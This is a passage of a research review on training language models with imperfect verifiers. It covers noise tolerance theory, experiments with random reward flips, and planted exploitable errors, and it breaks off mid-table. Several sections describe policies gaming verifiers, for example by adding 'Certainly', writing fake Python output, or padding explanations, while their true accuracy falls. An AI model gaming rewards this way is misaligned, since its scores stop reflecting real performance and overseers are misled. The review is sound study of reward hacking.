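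The same mode wins even with a perfect verifier, because the update rule causes it to win. With ordinary updates, the more common of any two equally rewarded modes tends to displace the other. Rad and colleagues note that the split between such modes would not drift on average under a natural-gradient update, which measures the size of a step by its effect on the probabilities instead of the logits.

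### Testing the sign of J

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They checked every rollout with unit tests, then changed some verdicts at random to produce a chosen FPR and FNR. Each group had eight rollouts, and there was no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Every setting ran for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, with five random seeds. The table shows how often the trained model solved a problem at the first attempt, on 594 other problems scored without the added errors. Before training, the pass rate was 12.8%.

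| J | FPR | FNR | Pass rate after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicts, the policy improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and lost nearly all its ability when J was −0.1. The pass rate also rose with J, although it differed slightly between the two settings with J = 0.3.

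The sizes of the changes match the equation less well. For a prompt with a starting pass rate of 12.8%, the equation gives a gap between right and wrong rollouts that is three to eight times as large at J = 0.3 as at J = −0.1. The policy should therefore have improved faster at J = 0.3 than it declined at J = −0.1, but it gained about 2 to 3 points and lost 12.6. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining model may write longer responses. Their training software gives zero reward to responses over the length limit, which would add false negatives and lower J further. That would be a systematic error, which the experiment was not meant to include.

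These runs also can't show what accuracy the policies would eventually reach. After 1,410 steps, the policy trained with J = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained with a perfect verifier. With more training it might have caught up, as the theory implies, or levelled off at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

A second experiment better supports the claim that noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained a larger model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat, on an easier task, GSM8K. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the baseline and can assign credit to individual tokens. Accuracy started at about 24%. After two passes through the data, it reached 63–64% with both a perfect verifier and a noisy one at J = 0.3. It stayed around 21–22% at J = 0 and fell to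 between 1% and 3% at J = −0.1.

### Flipping the verdict for a whole question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had already found similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems, sampling four rollouts for each. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1.

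Without flips, accuracy on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, but training collapsed at 50%. These results fit the theory, since J is 1 minus twice the flip rate. At 40% flips, J is 0.2, and a right answer gets an average reward of 0.6 while a wrong one gets 0.4. At 50%, J is 0 and both get 0.5.

Lv and colleagues report only the first 150 steps because accuracy had levelled off by then. Their experiment is therefore more informative about final accuracy than Rad and colleagues' Python runs, and it shows a gap of nearly 4 points at the highest tolerable flip rate. With batches of 128, those steps cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so a question with flipped rewards had little chance to come up again, and the policy had little opportunity to learn its false answer.

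The tolerance depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-3B also coped with 40% flips, though it learned noticeably more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at a flip rate of only 30%. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts a delay rather than a collapse. Lv and colleagues restrict their claim to models that already reason well before reinforcement learning. That restriction fits the results, but Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't explain them, because under it a weaker model should only start with a higher p.

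Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked more closely at how the errors are arranged. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes. They reversed test results at a rate of 10% in four ways. The table shows the highest average share of tests passed on 90 other problems during training.

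| What each random flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for every rollout in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for every rollout in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the whole group reduced performance by at most 1.4 points. Flips applied to rollouts separately reduced it by 3.0 to 4.6 points, although the overall error rate was the same. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two seeds, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern is the same in both models.

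The arithmetic of GRPO may explain this. If a group's rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, reversing all of them gives 0, 0, 1, 1, and every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If each group has a 10% chance of being reversed, the average update on every prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. Groups whose rewards are all the same produce no update, whether or not they are reversed.

Separate flips change the comparisons inside a group. If all 16 rollouts fail every test and each has a 10% chance of a full reversal, the verifier wrongly accepts at least one of them 81% of the time, which pushes the policy toward a random wrong program. These pushes average out over many steps, but they add variance. Separate flips also weaken the useful signal more on hard prompts. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the signal falls to 0.35 of its normal size, instead of 0.8, on a prompt that the policy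 solves 2% of the time.

Lv and colleagues expected separate flips to be milder than shared ones, so they flipped rewards for whole questions. They thought separate flips would only make the reward sparser and slow convergence, with little effect on final performance. They used PPO, which does not compute its baseline from the group, so the explanation above does not directly apply. Under GRPO, however, shared flips are the milder kind, so tolerating them is weaker evidence that a model would tolerate a verifier that errs separately on each rollout.

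Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips, using three to six seeds per setting for Qwen3 8B. The best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.896 at 20% flips, 0.880 at 30%, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The score before training was 0.487. Taking the best checkpoint of each run can make the results look better than they are, so they also averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. By that measure, the loss was under 1 point at flip rates up to 20% and 2 points at 30%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

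At a 40% error rate, the first attempt passed all three tests 75.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% without errors. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts passed was 89.4% in both cases. The policy trained with errors could still find the right programs but produced them less reliably, as one would expect if the errors had only slowed its learning.

The improvement at 50% flips, where J is zero and the theory predicts none, probably comes from a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a properly marked code block. Plesner and colleagues never reversed this penalty, so the policy could learn to finish its answer in the required format even when the test results were useless. Early responses often ran out of space before they finished, so part of the improvement in every run may reflect formatting instead of better programming. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well the policy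 learns to program despite the noise.

A smaller check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 without verifier errors, to 0.604 with 5% whole-group flips, and to 0.603 with 30%. Each setting had one seed, and the training algorithm was related to GRPO.

### Verifiers that make their own errors

The errors described so far all came from a random number generator. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a judge model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 and finished at 0.869, close to the result with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the same model peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and finished at 0.652.

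Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the small judge was less precise, meaning that a larger share of what it accepted was wrong. The rewards it gave kept rising while the share of tests that the programs really passed declined. If verifier errors only slowed learning, the true reward should have risen too, though more slowly. Plesner and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent with overoptimization, in which a policy improves its score at the expense of the real goal. But they had one run per judge and did not identify any particular exploit.

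Lv and colleagues found something similar with reward models trained on human ratings of open-ended answers. They used these models to train Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-4o compare the results. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but of about 25 points over the one trained with a 65% accurate model. Accuracy may not fully explain this, because the weakest reward model's scores also clustered around the middle and separated good answers from bad ones less sharply.

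In another experiment they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases associated with careful reasoning, such as "first I need to", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, almost as high as with a correct answer key, and then declined. The model had learned to keep revisiting its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after finding the right answer.

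Lv and colleagues take the early rise as evidence that reinforcement mostly brings out reasoning the model had already learned. They think this also explains why training tolerates flips, because a response with a wrong answer can still contain useful reasoning. Rad and colleagues' explanation does not depend on this benefit, since right answers still earn more on average as long as J is positive. Neither explanation fits the later decline. The policy could produce the phrases in any response, and more training made the result worse.

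### What the argument assumes

Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong mode has the same chance of acceptance, which is why a single number, J, can determine the direction of learning. If some wrong modes pass more often than others, the result can fail even when J is positive.

Consider again the verifier that accepts any response containing "Certainly". Suppose that on some prompt 20% of rollouts are right, 60% are wrong but contain the word, and 20% are wrong without it. The verifier accepts the first 80%. Its FPR is 60/80, or 75%, and its FNR is zero, so J is 0.25 and the equation for p says that accuracy should rise. But right answers and wrong answers with the keyword both have an advantage of +0.5, while the rest have −2. Multiplying each advantage by the mode's probability gives the expected push on its logit:

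| Mode | Probability | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Wrong, with the keyword | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, without the keyword | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 |

A mode gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise, which is 0.12 here. The right mode's logit rises by only 0.10, so accuracy falls. The two accepted modes compete as two correct methods would, and the wrong one is more common.

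The other assumption is that the error rates stay fixed. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the FPR and FNR may drift as the policy changes, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment. A positive J at the start then doesn't guarantee the direction of later steps, as the keyword verifier illustrates. Their experiments all held both rates constant.

The flips in the other experiments were also independent of what the model wrote. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, about 33 times over 260 steps, so an error on one pass was usually absent on the next. They state that this does not model a verifier with persistent blind spots. Rad and colleagues' theory treats each prompt separately and leaves out the parameters that prompts share, so it cannot describe a habit that the policy learns on one prompt and carries over to others.

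## The case that learnable false positives decide the outcome

Two research groups have planted verifier errors that reward habits of this kind, in tasks simple enough for a program to compute the true reward of every rollout. In both studies, some policies ended up far worse than policies trained with a perfect verifier, and a few ended up worse than they were before training.

### Planted errors in decimal sums

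Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on decimal sums with three to six terms. They started from an exact checker and added one kind of error at a time. Each run lasted 500 steps of DAPO, with 64 sums per step and four rollouts per sum. Each sum appeared only once, so the policy could not memorize answers, and the training rollouts gave unbiased measurements of the true reward, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

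Some verifiers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that contained, or lacked, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. Two accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the correct one, as a checker with a loose numerical tolerance would. Two more accepted any response containing "Certainly" or "python". These keywords imitate a known weakness of LLM judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had FPRs of up to 35% when grading responses that consisted only of punctuation.

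The table shows results on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. "First" is the percentage of attempts that were right, and "any of 16" is the percentage of sums with at least one right attempt.

| Verifier error during training | Qwen, first | Qwen, any of 16 | OLMo, first | OLMo, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| None | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
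| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Rejects right answers without one | 85.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 68.2 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
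| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Qwen lost at most 3.4 points to random errors, even at a rate of 50%, much as Rad and colleagues would expect. At that rate, OLMo lost 6.1 points to random false positives and 13.5 to random false negatives. Egashira and colleagues classify these runs as delayed, whereas Gupta and Joshi classify the 80.0 result as a lower endpoint. The learning rate shrank during each run, so a curve that had flattened by step 500 would not show whether longer training could close the gap.

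The systematic false positives did much more damage. Excluding "python", they lowered Qwen's final score by 16 to 21 points and OLMo's by 39 to 43, even though OLMo was the larger model and learned more from the exact checker. After training with either tolerance, OLMo was also less likely to find the right answer in 16 attempts than before training. Qwen's remaining improvement may overstate how much arithmetic it learned, because the untrained model already scored 53.3 when sampled less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6.

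### Why one word stalls training and the other destroys it

The two keyword verifiers follow the same rule, yet Qwen scored 64.3 with one and 0.6 with the other. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with sample responses to the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The policy trained with "Certainly" opens with that word, then works through the subtraction and the addition and gets 79.637. The policy trained with "python" opens with a statement that it will use Python, writes a short program, and adds an output block containing −33.054. The program was never run, and the policy generated the number itself.

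In ordinary text, "Certainly" tends to come before a helpful answer, and the policy can add it without changing how it works out the sum. Once nearly every rollout contains the word, the verifier accepts them all, the advantages are zero, and training stops improving the arithmetic, so the policy keeps roughly the skill it had by then. It solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, almost as many as the policy trained without errors, but training no longer rewarded it for solving them consistently.

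The word "python" tends to come before code, and here Qwen wrote code instead of step-by-step working. The verifier accepted the invented results, so training didn't push the policy back toward calculation. After training, Qwen found at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 4.0% of the sums, down from 86.2% before. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether responses containing the trigger tend to be right or wrong, and on how common the trigger is at the start of training.

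Both policies can earn nearly the maximum verifier reward. Moya and colleagues describe the difference by splitting accuracy into two factors. If the verifier never rejects right answers, then

accuracy = share of responses accepted × (1 − share of accepted responses that are wrong)

Suppose acceptance rises from 20% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from zero to 40%. Accuracy improves from 20% to 36%, even though the policy is learning the exploit. If acceptance then rises to 100% and the wrong share to 70%, accuracy falls to 30%. Moya and colleagues prove that true reward falls during training exactly when growth in the wrong share lowers accuracy by more than rising acceptance raises it. Once the verifier accepts nearly everything, acceptance can barely rise further, so growth in the wrong share reduces accuracy.

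J also fails to predict the direction of learning in the "python" runs. The verifier never rejects a right answer, so J is 1 minus the FPR and cannot be negative. In Rad and colleagues' equation, only a negative J makes accuracy fall, yet accuracy fell almost to zero in these runs. The keyword breaks the equation's assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

### A narrower tolerance that does more harm

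Accepting answers within a numerical tolerance is a more natural verifier error than rewarding a keyword, and it produced a similar plateau. The false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. By then almost every rollout was close enough to pass, and an exact answer received no more reward than an approximate one.

Egashira and colleagues then kept only one side of the tolerance interval, so the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one, or only below it. For the sum above, a verifier with only the upper side of the 10% tolerance accepts answers from 79.637 to about 87.6. The one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers and no new ones, so its initial FPR is lower and its initial J is higher. Yet training with it gave worse results than training with the full interval, especially for OLMo, and could collapse where training with the full interval only plateaued.

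They suggest that a one-sided error pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. This is plausible because of where the right answer falls in the accepted interval. When the verifier accepts the full interval, the right answer is in the middle, so a policy that makes small mistakes in both directions passes most often by aiming for the right answer. When it accepts only the upper half, the right answer is at the lower edge, and an answer just 0.001 too low fails. The same policy would then pass more often by aiming higher, at about 83.6.

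This is stronger evidence against relying on initial error rates than the comparison between keywords, because the keywords differ in many ways. The other verifier wrongly accepts everything that the one-sided verifier wrongly accepts. The one-sided verifier is therefore at least as good on any measure that only counts errors on the starting policy's responses, but training with it gives worse results.

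The main results were similar with Dr. GRPO and SAPO, both related to GRPO. The one exception was that, with Dr. GRPO and a numerical tolerance, accuracy declined slightly after about step 200 instead of staying on a plateau. Across three random seeds, the accuracy reached under systematic false positives varied somewhat, but the pattern of plateaus and collapses stayed the same. In OLMo3-32B, trained for only 250 steps, random errors also delayed learning, and accuracy again plateaued with "Certainly" and with the tolerance and collapsed with "python".

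The starting model mattered more. With "Certainly", Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python", reached a much lower plateau than the base models. With numerical tolerances, it collapsed at every threshold except the smallest, 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues think it collapsed because it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to make it more accurate. The same tolerance can therefore cause a plateau in one model and a collapse in another.

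A systematic false positive can also be too hard for the policy to exploit fully. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. The policy exploited the error more when the interval was wide or lay near 300 tokens, the length its responses settled at under the exact checker.

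### An exact reward for explanations

A decimal sum is either right or wrong, but in many tasks the verifier gives partial credit, for example for the quality of an explanation. The equivalent of a false positive in these tasks is an inflated score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a task of this kind in which a program can still calculate the true reward.

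The task uses policy gates, programs that allow or block an AI agent's requests according to written access rules. "Policy" here means those rules, not the model being trained. Ten features describe each request: the tool, the access level, the destination, whether the content includes personal, credential or financial data, the requester's authentication and role, the stated purpose, and the number of earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to check every one.

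A companion paper, *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a rule that blocks a request if the content contains credentials, the destination is a public or unknown site, and the tool can send data out. Suppose an intern tries to email credentials to a public site, and no other rule applies. The credentials, the destination and the tool are together a minimal sufficient reason for blocking the request, meaning that they force the decision whatever the other seven features are, and no two of them would be enough.

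The model under training sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program lists the features that the explanation cites and compares them with the minimal reasons. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of a single minimal reason that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for misstating the decision,

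true reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Citing exactly the three relevant features gives a reward of 1. Citing two of them gives 0.80, because recall drops to two thirds, and citing all ten features gives 0.46, because precision drops to 0.3. Arunkumar and colleagues call this a process reward because it scores the reasons for a decision instead of the decision.

They then built seven kinds of faulty verifier by changing one part of this calculation:

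- The outcome-only verifier checks only that the explanation states the right decision.
- The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features force the decision, and ignores whether all of them are needed.
- The recall-only verifier drops precision from the formula.
- The noisy verifier randomly adds features to the list of cited ones or removes them, with a chance of 5%, 15% or 30% per feature.
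- The coarse verifier treats related features, such as the three kinds of sensitive data, as the same.
- The out-of-date verifier uses a gate with one rule missing.
- The judge, a Claude Haiku model, replaces the program that lists the cited features.

Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it gives the higher score to whichever of two explanations has the lower true reward, with ties counted as half. They estimated it from prepared explanations, some accurate, some incomplete, and some padded with every feature. The outcome-only verifier's selection error is close to chance (0.5) because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision and therefore tie. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

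### Padding, stalled training and harmless errors

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier, with eight rollouts per group, and tested it on 96 requests from gates it had not seen. The true reward before reinforcement learning was 0.731. Where the table shows two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average score | Final true reward | Steps without an update |
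|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Accurate | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 | 137 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | Too high | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Out-of-date | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Judge | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 | 26 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | Too low | 0.821 | 0 |
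| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | Too low | 0.641 | 0 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's average score on the test requests reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Leaving out a relevant feature can lower the sufficiency score, but adding an irrelevant one never does, so the safest strategy is to cite everything. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered, and received a verifier score of 1.00 and a true reward of 0.55.

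Padding works on any request, so it is an input-independent exploit like "Certainly". The explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only for longer responses would have missed it. The recall-only verifier also led to padding. Its score reached 0.974, while the true reward ended at 0.692.

The outcome-only run stalled for a different reason. The prompt already states the decision, so nearly every rollout repeated it correctly and earned the full score from the start. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards did not differ and so produced no update, and the true reward hardly moved. Arunkumar and colleagues call this starvation. It resembles the later part of the "Certainly" runs, except that the policy did not have to learn a trigger first. The outcome-only verifier would have provided more training signal on a task where the model had to work out the decision itself.

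Some verifiers were wrong about the level of the reward but did little harm. By the end of training, the out-of-date verifier underrated explanations by more than 0.3, yet the policy did about as well as with the exact verifier. Subtracting the group mean cancels an error that lowers all the scores together. The judge scored explanations 0.884 on average at the start, when the true reward was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the policy finished at 0.865. The coarse verifier did almost as well, although one of its two runs fell 0.065 short of the exact verifier's average, more than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set for a harmless error.

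The results with noisy verifiers complicate the claim that exploitable errors are the dangerous ones. With a 15% or 30% chance of error per feature, the final true reward was about as low as with the sufficiency verifier, even though the noisy verifiers contained no planted exploit. The 15% rate is much harsher than it sounds, though, because it alters the feature list for about 80% of the explanations. The errors also aren't random in Egashira and colleagues' sense, because the effect of adding or removing a feature depends on how many features the explanation cites.

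The training algorithm also had a large effect. An earlier version did not limit the size of the gradient and used a higher learning rate and smaller groups. In that version, the policy trained with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083, and one run with the exact verifier fell to 0.401. Because unstable training can cause a collapse as well as verifier errors, it is important to compare against an exact verifier under the same settings.

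### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the harm from measurements of the verifier. They define damage as the average final true reward of the two exact-verifier runs, 0.871, minus that of the run in question. On their 13 runs with faulty verifiers, they fitted

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The last factor matters because a verifier cannot mislead the policy on steps when it gives every rollout the same score. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. It does much worse on the outcome-only run, for which it gives 0.07 when the actual damage was 0.16.

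By this measure, optimistic errors did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic errors for the same amount of misranking (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Arunkumar and colleagues argue that an inflated score steers the policy toward bad behavior, while a score that is too low mostly wastes the signal from good behavior.

However, the comparison doesn't separate the direction of an error from its structure. Among the pessimistic verifiers, only the noisy ones did substantial damage, and a policy has little to learn from noise. The optimistic verifiers all had systematic errors. The ratio of 2.3 could reflect how learnable the errors were rather than whether they raised or lowered the score. Despite this ratio, the optimistic verifiers didn't always do more harm in total, since 30% noise did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier.

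### What a second implementation confirmed

The first experiments ran on a single laptop, so Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in another software framework and repeated the work in eight more configurations. They varied the numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of initial training, and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. They wrote down most of their predictions before the runs.

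The sufficiency verifier overrated explanations in every configuration, by 0.14 to 0.31. All ten policies trained against it cited more features and had a lower true reward than their exact-verifier counterparts, seven of them by more than two standard errors. The recall-only verifier did more damage than the sufficiency verifier, and the coarse and out-of-date verifiers were again nearly harmless. Optimistic errors were again more damaging for the same amount of misranking, this time by a factor of 3.2, but the interval of 1.0 to 10.5 is too wide to confirm the size of the ratio.

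The amount of damage did not replicate. For the sufficiency verifier, it averaged 0.218 in the original experiments but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested whether the precision or the number of trainable parameters explained the gap, and neither did. Noise of 15% caused damage of only 0.01 to 0.02 in the new runs, compared with about 0.2 before. The results therefore support predictions about which behavior a verifier will encourage much better than predictions about how much damage will result.

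One test suggests that a policy needs some skill before the exploit harms its performance. After standard initial training, the sufficiency verifier reduced Phi-3.5-mini's performance by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. After longer initial training, the reduction was 0.087. For Qwen3-4B, longer initial training did not clearly increase the damage, so more skill may not add to the damage once a policy passes some threshold.

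### From planted errors to ordinary ones

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried 14 publicly available sets of access rules, written for purposes such as photo sharing and cloud computing. The model that had learned to pad kept padding when it explained decisions under five of them. It covered 96.5% of the relevant reason on average, but only 70% of what it cited was relevant. Its average true reward was still 0.779, the highest of the six models compared, although the differences were within the margin of error. The minimal reasons under these rules are short, and the reward formula, which balances precision against recall, did not penalize padding enough to reveal it. The true reward is exact only in the sense that a program can calculate it, and it still depends on the designers' choice of formula.

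The base model already scored 0.759 on the public rules, so it had little left to learn from training on them directly. With the exact verifier, 85 of 150 steps produced no update, and none of the faulty verifiers measurably hurt performance.

In their companion paper, Arunkumar and colleagues report padding and starvation even with a verifier that makes no mistakes. A reward that gave more weight to sufficiency than to brevity encouraged padding, and starvation occurred when a policy that already earned the maximum reward stopped learning. They attribute both to the shape of the reward. The sufficiency verifier can likewise be described as checking the wrong property correctly. Its scores are errors only relative to the fuller reward the designers intended.

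Narrow experiments like these can refute the general claim that training succeeds whenever J is positive. They can't establish how often ordinary verifiers contain errors that a policy will learn to exploit, because the researchers chose the errors and the keywords worked on every prompt. Egashira and colleagues point out that a real verifier may have several faults at once, which may depend on the prompt as well as the response. The models were also small, apart from OLMo3-32B, and the policies in Arunkumar and colleagues' study had at most about 4 billion parameters. The rest of the literature is not much broader. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy. Of these, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. They also cite a study of natural false positives, in which Zhang trained a model against programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The verifier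 reward was inflated, but the false positives did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on other problems did not fall.

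## The case that errors nobody exploits still do lasting damage

Verifier errors can lower final accuracy even when no keyword, layout or other habit earns undeserved reward. The evidence comes mainly from Zhu and Kang's work on wrong answer keys and from experiments with random flips.

### Answer keys built from a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang started from a dataset that seemed to show that rewarding wrong answers does little damage. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had collected wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection, and used them as the answer key for training the same model. Although all of these answers were supposedly wrong, the trained model's score on MATH-500 was within 5 points of that of a model trained with correct answers.

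When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these keys, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, so other valid answers were counted as mistakes. In other cases the checker failed to recognize the right answer in a different notation. To remove such cases, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a program to compare the supposed mistakes with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge whether any that didn't match were equivalent to a listed answer. They inspected samples of the judge's decisions, revised its instructions, and found no errors in a final sample of 100, which puts its error rate below about 3%. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

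They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes through the data, with 16 rollouts per problem. When the answer key was wrong for every problem, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. A policy rewarded just for putting an answer in a box did about as well as the one trained on wrong keys, or up to 5.6 points better, so most of the gain from wrong keys probably came from formatting.

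The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no share low enough to be harmless. Wrong keys also seemed to do more than slow learning. With all keys wrong, average accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the run with right keys kept improving until about step 600. With half the keys wrong, accuracy on AIME showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. The policy trained only on wrong keys also wrote shorter responses, and it scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model when given several attempts at each problem.

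Five modified training algorithms did little better than standard GRPO when half the keys were wrong. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys, and none gained more than 2 points on every benchmark. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues probably failed because it uses one error rate for all prompts. The verifier almost never rejects correct answers when the key is correct and almost always rejects them when it is wrong, so an average rate of 50% describes neither case. The corrected reward therefore still favors the answer that matches a wrong key. Limiting the size of an update doesn't change its direction, and discarding groups whose rollouts all get the same reward still leaves in any prompt where some but not all rollouts match the wrong key.

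Zhu and Kang also tested errors that human annotators had made. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 (62%) of 600 sampled pairs. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy on a separate test set whose errors had also been corrected. Training lasted ten passes through the data, by which time the training reward had stopped rising.

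### Why a wrong answer the model favors does more harm

Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, makes one common mistake 40% of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the answer key lists the common mistake as correct, nearly every group of 16 rollouts includes some matches. The mistake has an average advantage of about +1.22, while the right answer has −0.82, the same as any other rejected answer. If the key instead lists a number that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups include a match. In the other groups, all rewards are zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

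Youden's J shows the same difference. On a prompt with a wrong key, the FNR is 100%, so J is minus the FPR. When the key is the common mistake, the FPR is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and J is −0.57. When the key is the rare number, J is almost zero. Rad and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that the policy will unlearn the right answer if the key is the common mistake, but barely change if it is the rare number.

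This also limits how strongly the runs with all keys wrong count against that theory, which guarantees learning only when J is positive. The mixed datasets are a better test. If half the keys contain such common mistakes and the other half are right, J is 0.21 across the whole dataset but −0.57 on every prompt with a wrong key. A positive overall J therefore doesn't rule out lasting damage.

Strictly speaking, a key that contains the policy's own mistake creates an exploitable false positive, but only on a single prompt. Zhu and Kang describe a loop of confirmation bias in which training reinforces errors the model was already inclined to make. In their runs, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with right ones, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, was 9% lower on average.

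*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* compares the two kinds of wrong label. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. In some runs they replaced correct labels with strings the model was unlikely to produce, and in others with wrong answers it had just produced. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 24.8%.

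| Share of wrong labels | Labels the policy is unlikely to produce | The policy's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
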